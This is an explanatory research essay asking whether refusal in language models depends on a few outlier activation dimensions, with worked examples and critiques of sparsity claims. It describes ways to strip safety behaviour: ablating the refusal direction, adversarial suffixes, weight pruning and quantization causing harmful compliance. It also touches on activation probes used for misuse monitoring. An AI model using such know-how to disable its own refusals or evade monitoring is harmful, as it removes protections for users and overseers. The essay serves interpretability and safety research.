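# Do safety behaviours in language models depend on a few outlier activation dimensions?

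## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it further to make it a chat assistant, and part of that training teaches it to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Researchers call this behaviour refusal, and much of what they know about how safety training works internally comes from studying it.

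A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. A few places in each list, called outlier dimensions, hold values far larger than the rest. Refusal depends heavily on one pattern of numbers, called the refusal direction. If that pattern were mainly in the outlier dimensions, a model's safety would depend on a handful of numbers out of thousands, and anything that disrupted them could remove that safety.

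### Coordinates and directions

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of d numbers, for each token. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Every block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the blocks so far have added. The vector's length d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

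The numbers in the stream for a given token at a given layer are that token's activations. A coordinate, or dimension, is one numbered entry, such as the 200th of 4,096. A direction is a vector of length one that usually mixes many coordinates. A model can read a direction as easily as a coordinate, because reading amounts to a dot product, which multiplies the activation and the direction entry by entry and adds up the products.

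Suppose a model's activations have only four coordinates, and the model refuses whenever the activation's reading along the direction u = (½, ½, ½, ½) is above 2. A harmful request produces the activation (3, 1, 2, 2). The reading is 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the model refuses. Subtracting the part of the activation that lies along u, which is (2, 2, 2, 2), leaves (1, −1, 0, 0). The reading is now 0, so the model no longer refuses. But the refusal doesn't depend on any single coordinate, because setting any one of the four to zero in the original activation leaves a reading of at least 2.5, which is still above the threshold.

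Suppose the model reads v = (1, 0, 0, 0) instead. The same activation gives 3, and the model again refuses. This time, wiping out the first coordinate ends the refusal, while wiping out the other three changes nothing. A direction like v, with most of its length in a few coordinates, is basis-aligned. The refusal depends on exactly one direction whether the model reads u or v, but it depends on a single coordinate only when the model reads v.

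In theory, no coordinate should be special. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would produce a model that behaves identically, with v turned into a mixture like u. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain that if training favours no particular coordinates, a feature should put about 1/√d of its magnitude into each one, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096.

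Their own 200-million-parameter model did not look like that. They measured kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are, which equals 3 for a bell curve. It was far above 3 for the model's activations and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They suspect the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates weight by weight and so treats the stored coordinates differently from other directions, but they do not consider this certain. Coordinates can therefore matter in a trained model, so it makes sense to ask whether refusal depends more on some of them than on others. Heavy tails alone do not answer that question, since they reflect extreme values of any kind.

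### The refusal direction

To find the direction that matters for refusal, researchers run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and subtract the averages:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The activations are usually taken at one of the last tokens before the reply begins, where they reflect the choice between refusing and complying. Subtracting the means cancels what the two sets of prompts share, such as chat formatting, and keeps their average differences. These may include incidental differences in topic or length, so a difference of means is only a candidate until someone tests it by intervening on it.

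Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, intervened on this direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased it from the residual stream, the models stopped refusing harmful instructions, so refusal needs the direction. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions, so the direction is also enough to produce a refusal. Other abilities changed little. They also found that adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an attacker appends to a request to get past a model's refusal, suppress the spread of this direction through the model.

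Later work supports the 2024 finding, but mainly for safety refusals in ordinary chat models. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with sets of one, two, three and five directions. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction worked nearly as well as five, and several different single directions worked about equally well. For refusals in general, such as those of a model instructed to decline every request, even five directions did not capture the behaviour. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They found that the written reasoning carries part of the refusal, so interventions on activations alone have less effect.

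### Low rank and sparsity

A behaviour is low-rank if a few directions control it, and sparse if a few coordinates do. Arditi and Wang and their colleagues counted directions. Their results don't show whether the behaviours are sparse, because a single direction can have nonzero components in every coordinate, as u does. Sparsity does imply low rank, since a behaviour confined to k coordinates can involve at most k independent directions.

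Sparsity comes in degrees, so it is useful to measure it. One way is to sort the squared entries of a direction, which add up to 1, from largest to smallest and count how many it takes to reach a given share of the total. Even a random direction is somewhat uneven, because some entries are larger by chance. With thousands of coordinates, the largest eighth or so of its entries hold half of the squared length, and the largest 55 per cent hold 95 per cent. A refusal direction should be called concentrated only if it reaches the same shares with clearly fewer entries.

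Papers often infer sparsity from low rank. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) steered four models using only the coordinates that hold 95 per cent of the refusal direction's squared length. These were a little over half of all coordinates, and steering through them kept most of the effect. They infer that refusal occupies "a small number of near-axis-aligned dimensions". But half of several thousand is not a small number, and a random direction would need about the same share of coordinates to hold 95 per cent of its squared length.

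Another confusion concerns the model's weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) traced safety in two Llama-2 chat models to about 3 per cent of the individual weights and, by another method, to about 2.5 per cent of the ranks, the simple components that make up a weight matrix. Removing either set raised the success rate of attacks from 0 to over 90 per cent while largely preserving the models' usefulness. Wei and colleagues call both sets sparse, but the 2.5 per cent counts directions, and neither figure measures how many coordinates of the residual stream are involved.

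*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026), a paper on compression, starts from the low rank of refusal directions and proves a bound for a set of "safety-critical channels". A channel here is one coordinate of the key and value vectors that attention stores for earlier tokens, not a coordinate of the residual stream. The bound assumes that such a set exists and is smaller than the full set of channels, which low rank does not guarantee.

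The same mistake is easy to make with neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a feed-forward block as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. Even if one neuron controlled a behaviour, its vector could have nonzero entries in every coordinate.

There is also some direct evidence that refusal vectors are redundant across coordinates. In *What Drives Representation Steering* (2026), researchers deleted coordinates at random from vectors that steer refusal, and most of the effect survived until they had deleted about 40 per cent. At that level of deletion, a direction like v would lose its entire effect in about two trials out of five.

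### Three claims

Three claims hide in the idea that safety depends on a few outlier dimensions, and each needs its own test:

1. The refusal direction lies mostly in a few coordinates.
2. Those coordinates are the model's outlier dimensions.
3. Refusal fails if something disturbs those dimensions.

The word "outlier" has more than one meaning in work on this subject. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses it for refusal itself, which it describes as a rare and formulaic kind of output that training fits much as it would fit an odd data point. This meaning is unrelated to activation dimensions.

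A refusal direction can be concentrated in a few dimensions without involving the outliers. Suppose that the average activation is (60, 2, 1, 5) on harmful prompts and (60, 2, 1, 1) on harmless ones. The first coordinate is an outlier, but it cancels when we subtract one average from the other, so r = (0, 0, 0, 4) lies wholly in the fourth. Real models have outliers that behave like this 60. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) cites work in which a small set of dimensions reaches thousands of times the median whatever the input. But a small relative change in a large value can still dominate r. If harmful prompts raised the first coordinate from 60 to 66, a change of one tenth, the difference of 6 would outweigh the difference of 4 in the fourth. We have to measure a given model's activations to find out which case it resembles.

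An overlap with the outliers would also not make refusal fragile by itself. A refusal signal could sit in an outlier dimension and survive a disturbance that is small compared with the gap between harmful and harmless prompts. Other parts of the model could also compensate for the damage. Siu and colleagues warn that this may happen in their own experiments when one block drops out, because the blocks form a chain.

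Fragility is weak evidence for either concentration or overlap. If damaging an outlier dimension garbles all of a model's output, refusals will disappear too, so an experimenter has to show that other abilities survived before drawing any conclusion about safety. Outliers can also do harm without carrying any refusal signal. Quantization saves memory by rounding numbers to a coarse grid that must reach the largest value, so an outlier widens the grid's spacing. With a spacing of 5, the activation (60, 1, 2, 2) becomes (60, 0, 0, 0), which preserves the outlier but loses whatever the small entries encoded. Xu and colleagues call this case "outlier-crushes-safety" and separate it from "outlier-as-safety", where the channels that matter for refusal are themselves the outliers. A model of either kind may lose refusals under compression, so counting lost refusals does not distinguish the two.

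These distinctions matter to people who run and guard language models. Xu and colleagues found that when Mistral-7B's attention cache was stored at 4 bits, the model complied with 15.2 per cent of the harmful requests it had refused at full precision, while its perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3 per cent. If a few known coordinates carried refusal, engineers could store those precisely and round the rest. Fine-tuning, the further training by which users adapt a model, can also weaken refusal, even when the new data are harmless. Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had identified as critical to safety, but this withstood only minor modifications. A short list of decisive coordinates would give developers something more definite to protect, and attackers a more definite target. Outlier dimensions could also affect monitoring. Kramár, Engels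 and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind now uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, against misuse in its public Gemini models. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs such tools, because newer models can work through more of a problem without writing out the steps. A probe on the residual stream reads the outlier dimensions along with all the others, and their large values could swamp the signal if it lies in coordinates with smaller values.

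## What outlier dimensions do in language models

Papers on language models use the word "outlier" for three patterns in the residual stream. Rogue dimensions are coordinates that dominate measures of similarity between activation vectors. Outlier features are coordinates with large values at most tokens. Massive activations are single enormous values at a few tokens. A coordinate can show more than one of these patterns, but the values differ by orders of magnitude, and removing them has very different effects on models.

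### Rogue dimensions

Researchers often compare two activation vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Each coordinate contributes one product to the sum, so we can work out how much of the similarity comes from each. For a = (30, 3, 0, 1) and b = (30, −1, 2, 3), the products in the last three coordinates are −3, 0 and 3, which add up to zero, so the vectors are unrelated on those coordinates. The first coordinate adds 900, and dividing by the product of the two lengths, 30.17 and 30.23, gives a cosine of 0.987. The vectors look almost identical because both have a 30 in the first coordinate.

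Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, made this calculation for random pairs of tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four older models with 768 coordinates each. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for more than 99 per cent of the average similarity. In XLNet's final layer, coordinate 667 averaged 180, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. They called such coordinates rogue dimensions, defining them by their effect on the similarity measure without setting a numerical threshold.

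To test whether the models depend on these coordinates, they then set each one to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the models' word predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. In BERT, a coordinate's influence on cosine similarity matched its effect on predictions more closely. The rogue dimensions mostly seemed to track punctuation and position, with distinctive values at full stops and at the first token.

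This was a mild test, though, because it targeted late layers, where little computation remains for an error to disrupt. The method also switched off a coordinate's gain and offset in the normalization step only after the coordinate had affected how much that step shrank all the others.

Outlier dimensions are easy to correct for when the only goal is to compare vectors. When Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted each coordinate's mean and divided by its standard deviation, the similarities between vectors agreed better with human judgements of word similarity in almost every layer.

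### Outlier features

Dettmers and colleagues described outlier features in 2022, in work on compressing models to 8 bits. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the Dettmers criterion: a coordinate is an outlier feature if its values exceed 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6 per cent of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. The paper reports 10 such features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B.

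Newer models also have outlier dimensions. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) plotted the activations of four recent open models and found that each has a few fixed coordinates with high values at nearly all tokens, which they call residual sinks. In Qwen3-Next, the sink is coordinate 1572. The largest value anywhere in that model's residual stream is only 38.5, so an outlier dimension can stand out without having huge values.

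*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that performance on downstream tasks fell significantly when Kovaleva and colleagues removed outlier dimensions in 2021. Qiu and colleagues tested a gentler intervention, capping every value in the residual stream during training. They used 2-billion-parameter models with a modified attention block that mostly prevents massive activations, leaving residual sinks as the main outliers. A cap of 1,000 raised the final training loss from 1.957 to 1.958, and a cap of 10 raised it to 1.960. These increases are small, but the models had all of training to adapt to the cap, while a finished model has no chance to adapt when it suddenly loses the same coordinates.

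### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA2-7B processed one short text, four of the roughly 40,000 values at a middle layer were massive. The largest was 2,622, and the median was 0.2. In this model, massive values always appear in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They arise abruptly in layer 2 and last until about layer 30 of 32.

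The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. In these models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a massive activation at the first token cannot encode whether the request after it is harmful.

But the model depends on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four values to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity became too large to compute, and average accuracy on five question sets fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. Replacing each of the four with its average also had no effect, so the model works as long as there are large constants in the right places.

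That result comes from two LLaMA2 models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range and found that the damage varies enormously:

| Model | Perplexity on WikiText | After zeroing massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
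| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B are from the same family but are near opposite ends of the range of damage. Models whose massive activations appear abruptly in the first few layers tend to be damaged more, but there are exceptions, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict the damage.

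In the LLaMA2 models, no outlier feature shares a coordinate with massive activations. The two overlap in Qwen3-235B-A22B, where Qiu and colleagues found that coordinate 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most other tokens. GPT-OSS has residual sinks but no massive activations. In a given paper, "the outlier dimensions" may refer to either kind, and the two need different tests.

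### How an early layer writes the spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations, which they call spikes, through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the spike into the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer does this. Each later block adds its output to the stream, and the spike persists through the middle blocks because the values they add are a hundred to a thousand times smaller. A few blocks near the end then cancel the spike by adding roughly the same amount with the opposite sign. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, report that in LLaMA2-13B an early layer writes −1,211 into coordinate 4743, and the last two layers write 415 and 824, a total of 1,239.

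A feed-forward block can produce such a large number because it multiplies two readings of the same input. In most current models it computes

FFN(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

where h is the token's normalized vector, the W's are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If the input doubles, both factors roughly double where the gate is open, and the output grows about fourfold.

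Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that for the spike coordinates of Llama 2 7B this reduces approximately to

output in coordinate k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

Here s is a direction that nearly all the spike coordinates share, and λ_k is very large for those coordinates and small for the rest. The few tokens whose vectors align closely enough with s therefore produce spikes in all of those coordinates at once, always in the same proportions.

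Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the input is enough to trigger the spike. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is coordinate 894. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that coordinate and stayed below 2 in all others, while later tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in coordinate 894. They also fed the block random vectors that didn't correspond to any text. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they moved it into coordinate 0 or 1742. They found such a coordinate in six models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

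They also dispute the earlier derivation's assumption that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged for spike tokens. Of their six models, only LLaMA-2-7B comes close to this. In the other five, the gate shuts off many neurons, but the output still grows with the square of the trigger's value, as in the earlier derivation.

The spike appears in different coordinates from the one that triggers it. In LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 310 triggers a spike in coordinates 1415 and 2533. Someone who looks only for the largest values in the residual stream would miss a coordinate that controls them.

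### From the spike to the attention sink

Each block normalizes a token's vector before using it. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the vector's root mean square and multiplies it by a learned gain g:

output in coordinate i = g_i x_i / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

The first token of LLaMA2-7B has values of 2,557 and −1,507 in its two spike coordinates. If each of the other 4,094 entries has size 0.2, the root mean square is about 46. Ignoring the gains, normalization turns the spikes into 55 and −32 and every other entry into 0.004. In a token without a spike, the same 0.2 would become 1. Almost nothing of the first token's word is left after normalization, so the block receives nearly the same vector whatever that word is.

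The attention block then takes this vector as input. For each token, it computes a query and compares that query with the key of every token the block can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight its token gets. The weights add up to 1, and the block uses them to average the tokens' value vectors. Since the spike token's input is nearly constant, so is its key, and training can shape the queries to match it. The spike token then gets a large share of the weight, which makes it an attention sink. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports this in the third layer of LLaMA2-7B, where the queries and the spike tokens' keys match in entries 58 and 122.

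The sink token's value vector is unusually small. A head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, must distribute all its attention weight even when no earlier token is useful. It can reduce its output by putting more of that weight on the sink. If it puts 90 per cent on a sink whose value vector is close to zero, the other tokens' contribution shrinks to about a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

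Sun, Chen and colleagues had instead interpreted the sink as a constant that attention adds to every token. An and colleagues tried to distinguish the two interpretations by training five versions of GPT-2. Outliers still formed when the model had a built-in constant or a constant weighted by context. They disappeared only in the two versions that gave attention another way to scale its output. This supports the view that the sink scales attention's output, at least in GPT-2. One of the two remedies, an extra learned key and value for each head, did not work when Owen and colleagues added it to a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, whose largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512.

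Mao and colleagues tested whether massive activations cause attention sinks in LLaMA-3.2-1B. They overwrote the first token's value in coordinate 894 just before the block that produces the massive activations. Normally the first token received 89 per cent of the attention in the next layer. When they set the value to −7.5 or below, the massive activations vanished and the share dropped to 46 per cent. Some of that remaining share arises because the first token can attend only to itself, and the second only to itself and the first.

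A model can also form a sink without a spike. Owen and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with a different function in place of normalization. Its largest activation was only 47, but attention still gathered on the first token, less strongly than before. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that developers can suppress the sink or the spike separately without making the model worse at predicting text. According to them, the two usually occur together because the model applies normalization before each block.

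### How an outlier rescales the other coordinates

Outlier features are large at most tokens, so they cannot single out one token as a sink. Qiu and colleagues propose that they serve the same function as sinks, but within the normalization step. Normalizing (10, 1, 1, 1) gives about (1.97, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20). If the first entry doubles to 20, the result is about (1.99, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), so the outlier barely changes while the other entries halve. A block can therefore scale all the other coordinates up or down for later blocks by changing the outlier coordinate.

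If this is the outlier's purpose, its own value should matter little after normalization, and the learned gains suggest that this is the case. In a 24-billion-parameter model that Qiu and colleagues trained, coordinate 304 was the residual sink. Most gains were close to 1, but the gain for coordinate 304 fell as low as 0.004. In the small example above, a gain of 0.004 on the first entry would reduce it to 0.008 and leave the others unchanged.

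Three training experiments with 2-billion-parameter models support the proposal:

- They replaced normalization with a function that treats each coordinate separately, so that no coordinate could rescale another. The largest activation dropped from 6,000 to 73, and the final loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216.
- They kept normalization but capped the activations. With a cap of 100 training broke down, and with a cap of 1,000 the loss rose slightly, to 1.970.
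- They gave the model a small learned gate after each normalization step, in a version that already had gated attention. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss fell too, from 1.957 to 1.951.

The gate result is the most informative because it shows that models perform better with some way to rescale, and that outliers are only one way to do it. It is less certain how much worse a model performs with no way to rescale. When Owen and colleagues made the same replacement for normalization in their LLaMA model, average accuracy fell only from 50.3 to 49.9 per cent.

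*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* tests a rival idea, that outliers arise because the residual stream has to serve as both a scratchpad and the place from which the model reads its answer. Its new architecture splits the stream into a scratchpad, which blocks can overwrite freely, and a protected part. The model reads its prediction only from the protected part. Models with 160 and 290 million parameters still formed an outlier in the protected part, which should have had none if the double duty were the cause. The outlier was in the same coordinate as on the scratchpad. In the larger model, this outlier was three times as large at the first token as on average. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected part made it more persistent.

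The paper concludes that outliers are functional, but its comparison is less clean than this conclusion implies. The outlier in the ordinary 290-million-parameter model was no bigger at the first token than elsewhere, so it was more like an outlier feature than a massive activation. A third model, with an extra normalization of queries and keys, had much weaker outliers and predicted text about as well. Together with the gate experiment, this suggests that models use outliers when they have them but can learn to manage without them.

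### Why particular coordinates

Rescaling explains why a large value is useful, but not why it sits in coordinate 304 instead of along a direction that mixes thousands of coordinates. The root mean square depends only on a vector's length, so an equally large component along a mixed direction would shrink everything else by the same amount.

Elhage and colleagues suspected the Adam optimizer after ruling out two other possible causes, layer normalization and the rounding of floating-point numbers. Caples and Neuhaus point out in a LessWrong forum post that this was reasoning by elimination, which is weaker than a direct test.

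Adam's weight-by-weight rescaling could favour the stored coordinates because it makes the direction of a step depend on the choice of axes. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. On the first step, a gradient of (3, 4) therefore becomes an equal step in both coordinates, along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam steps along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old axes. Plain gradient descent would move along the original (3, 4) direction in either case.

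*From Attention to Activation* (2024) tests this directly with OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates the gradients before computing their running averages, so that Adam's rescaling no longer follows the stored coordinates. With OrthoAdam, the activations' kurtosis fell sharply and the outliers almost disappeared. *S2D* (2026) summarizes other experiments with consistent results. In one, models trained with Adam reached an excess kurtosis above 100, while models trained with plain gradient descent stayed much lower. In another, making Adam less adaptive reduced the outliers.

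Qiu and colleagues report that *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) traces outlier features to the normalization step, because they persist even without its learned gains. This is compatible with the explanation based on Adam if normalization makes a large component useful and Adam aligns it with a single coordinate. OrthoAdam's success fits this reading but does not prove it, because a model with low kurtosis could still have one very large component along a direction that mixes coordinates.

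On either explanation, outliers come from how developers build and train language models in general. An and colleagues found them in the same places and at nearly the same sizes in LLaMA2-7B and its chat version. The training that teaches a model to refuse therefore did not create them, though the model's refusals could still depend on them.

### Why lost refusals can mislead

Zeroing an outlier dimension can change the scale of every other coordinate or destroy the attention sink. Refusals may then disappear only because the model can no longer write any coherent reply.

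In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) looked for the weights that produce massive activations in Llama-3-8B and set five rows in each of two matrices to zero, about 0.0005 per cent of the model's parameters. Average accuracy on five question sets fell from 73 to 39 per cent. The instruction-tuned version of the model stopped answering and repeated the user's prompt. A program that detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would record this as a failure to refuse, although the model had not complied with anything. The same change also damaged the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, raising its average perplexity from 3.6 to 1,135.

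The damage also depends on where an experimenter intervenes. Raman and colleagues zeroed the spikes in LLaMA2-13B just before the last matrix of the feed-forward block, and perplexity went from 4.36 to 4.37. When they zeroed the spikes just after that matrix, perplexity rose above a million. The first result is hard to reconcile with the collapse that Oh and colleagues caused by switching off the weights that produce the same intermediate values. Because the location matters so much, two teams could both report removing "the massive activations" and reach opposite conclusions about refusal.

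The same problem affects claims about other abilities. Kovaleva and colleagues found that performance fell when they removed outlier dimensions, and the *Primer* takes this as a sign that those dimensions encode task-specific knowledge. Removing a coordinate that only sets the scale of the others would also lower performance.

Besides checking the model's other abilities, an experimenter can set the outlier to its average value instead of zero. This keeps the large constant the model needs and removes the variation between prompts. If the model still refuses with the average but not with zero, it needed the constant, and the coordinate was not distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If refusals drop with the average while other abilities hold up, the evidence that the coordinate carries a safety signal is much stronger.

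This control suits outlier features, which are present at the tokens where a model processes the request and determines how to reply. It tests very little for a massive activation at the first token, because that value is almost constant. In that case, it makes more sense to use a model that can lose its massive activations without harm. Zeroing them in Gemma-3-12B or Phi-4 hardly changes perplexity, so a sharp fall in refusals in either model would be difficult to attribute to general damage.

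## How many coordinates carry the refusal direction

In 2026, two teams tested how many coordinates of a refusal vector they had to keep to steer a model. One team needed about half of the coordinates, while the other got nearly the full effect from nine out of 3,072. The results differ mainly because the teams chose the coordinates differently.

### What a random direction looks like

To get a random direction, we can draw one number per coordinate from a bell curve and then scale the whole vector to length one. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, the entries larger in size than a cutoff c make up a fraction

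p = 2(1 − Φ(c))

of all entries, and together they hold a fraction

q = p + 2c φ(c)

of the squared length. Here φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at c, and Φ(c) is the area under it to the left of c. The second formula is the integral of z²φ(z) over both tails. At c = 0.593, p is 0.553 and q is 0.950, and at c = 1.538, p is 0.124 and q is 0.500. This gives the baseline of about 55 per cent of the coordinates for 95 per cent of the squared length and about 12 per cent for half. These fractions are the same for any large number of coordinates.

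The counts that Siu and colleagues give for the refusal directions of four chat models are close to this baseline:

| Share of squared length | Random direction | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini | Mistral-Small-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44.5% | 40.1% | 41.8% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| 95% | 55.3% | 50.9% | 53.1% | 54.3% | 54.3% |

The refusal directions need only one to four percentage points fewer coordinates than a random direction. Siu and colleagues argue that their sparsity "would not hold generically for an arbitrary direction", but at these thresholds it very nearly does. (One of their tables lists a threshold of 97.5 per cent for Qwen3-4B, where a random direction would need 64 per cent of the coordinates. Two other tables give 95 per cent, which fits the counts better.)

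Their analysis of the attention and MLP blocks that build up the refusal direction suggests a reason. They found that different blocks write their largest values into different coordinates, and they conclude that many sparse contributions happen to add up to a sparse total. But sums of many independent contributions tend towards a bell curve, so the finding fits a random-looking direction at least as well as a sparse one.

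### A few large entries

The refusal directions do not perfectly match a random direction. Siu and colleagues describe their entries as roughly Gaussian with heavy tails. They define an outlier as an entry more than 2.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles, and they found one in Gemma-2-2B, one in Phi-4-mini and eight in Qwen3-4B.

For a bell curve, the quartiles are at ±0.674 standard deviations, so the interquartile range is 1.349 and the rule sets the limit at 0.674 + 2.5 × 1.349 = 4.05 standard deviations. About one entry in 19,000 lies beyond that. The four models have between 2,304 and 5,120 coordinates, so a random direction would have 0.1 to 0.3 outliers on average. A single outlier is therefore weak evidence that a direction differs from a random one, since a random direction would have at least one about 11 per cent of the time in Gemma-2-2B and 15 per cent in Phi-4-mini. The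 eight outliers in Qwen3-4B are far more than chance would be likely to produce.

The number of coordinates needed to reach 95 per cent of the squared length is a poor measure of how much the outliers hold, because it barely changes with their size. If one coordinate held a quarter of the squared length and the others followed a bell curve, the direction would need 51 per cent of its coordinates to reach 95 per cent of the squared length and 39 per cent to reach 90 per cent. The figures for Gemma-2-2B are 50.9 and 40.1 per cent, so its one outlier could hold a fifth or more of the squared length. The same figures would also fit a direction with slightly heavy tails across hundreds of coordinates. Counting the coordinates needed to reach half of the squared length would separate these cases better, because the single large entry would lower that count from 12 per cent to between 6 and 7 per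 cent.

Most of a refusal direction is spread across coordinates about as evenly as a random direction, but a few coordinates may hold a sizeable minority of it. This does not establish whether those coordinates are also the outlier dimensions of the model's activations.

*REPIT* (Siu, Henry and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller count, reporting that its edit of a refusal vector is confined to 100 to 200 dimensions. The method takes a refusal vector for one topic and subtracts a correction, which is part of what that vector shares with the vectors for other topics. The 100 to 200 dimensions are the entries of the correction that lie more than two standard deviations from its mean, so the count describes the correction rather than the refusal direction itself. They make up 3.8 to 5.1 per cent of all entries, about the same as the 4.6 per cent expected in a random vector with normally distributed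 entries.

These entries are not strictly residual-stream coordinates either, since the method computes the correction after a whitening step that mixes the coordinates. When Siu, Henry and colleagues set all the other entries of the correction to zero, the steering results changed by less than 5 percentage points. If the correction's entries followed a bell curve, the ones they kept would hold only about a quarter of its squared length. The method evidently still works without much of its correction, and a random 5 per cent of the entries might have worked as well.

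### Steering through half of the coordinates

Siu and colleagues then tested whether the largest entries are enough for steering. They removed the refusal direction from each model's activations at one layer and counted how many of 512 harmful prompts got a harmful answer, as judged by another model, LlamaGuard 3.

The sparse version measured the component along the refusal direction using only the 51 to 54 per cent of coordinates with the largest entries, and it was 97 to 102 per cent as effective as the full version. In a stricter test, the intervention was limited to the outputs of a selected 28 to 48 per cent of earlier blocks. The sparse version then kept 86 to 99 per cent of the full effect, compared with 88 to 101 per cent when every coordinate was used.

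The share of the squared length explains almost all of this success. Suppose the refusal direction, before scaling, is r = (4, 2, 2, 1). This is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, so the dot product with r differs between the two averages by 16 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 25. The first three coordinates contribute 24 of the 25, so an intervention that uses only those three closes 96 per cent of the average gap along r, while one that uses only the last coordinate closes 4 per cent.

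Any set of coordinates that holds 95 per cent of the squared length closes 95 per cent of the average gap, however many coordinates it contains. The experiment shows that closing 95 per cent of the gap works about as well as closing all of it, and the same would be true of a direction with no large entries. With smaller sets, the effect fell roughly in line with this arithmetic. Around 10 per cent of the coordinates kept up to half of the effect, and in a random direction the largest 10 per cent of entries hold 44 per cent of the squared length.

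Siu and colleagues ran two controls to show that the specific coordinates matter. In one, they steered with only the coordinates that the sparse version had left out. These were 46 to 49 per cent of all coordinates, about as many as the sparse version kept, yet the effect fell to between 1 and 14 per cent of the full version's. They take this to confirm that the large entries have a special function. But the left-out coordinates hold only 5 per cent of the squared length, so they close only 5 per cent of the gap, and a random direction would fail this test in the same way. A slightly larger set, which held 10 per cent of the squared length, produced at most 15 per cent of the full effect.

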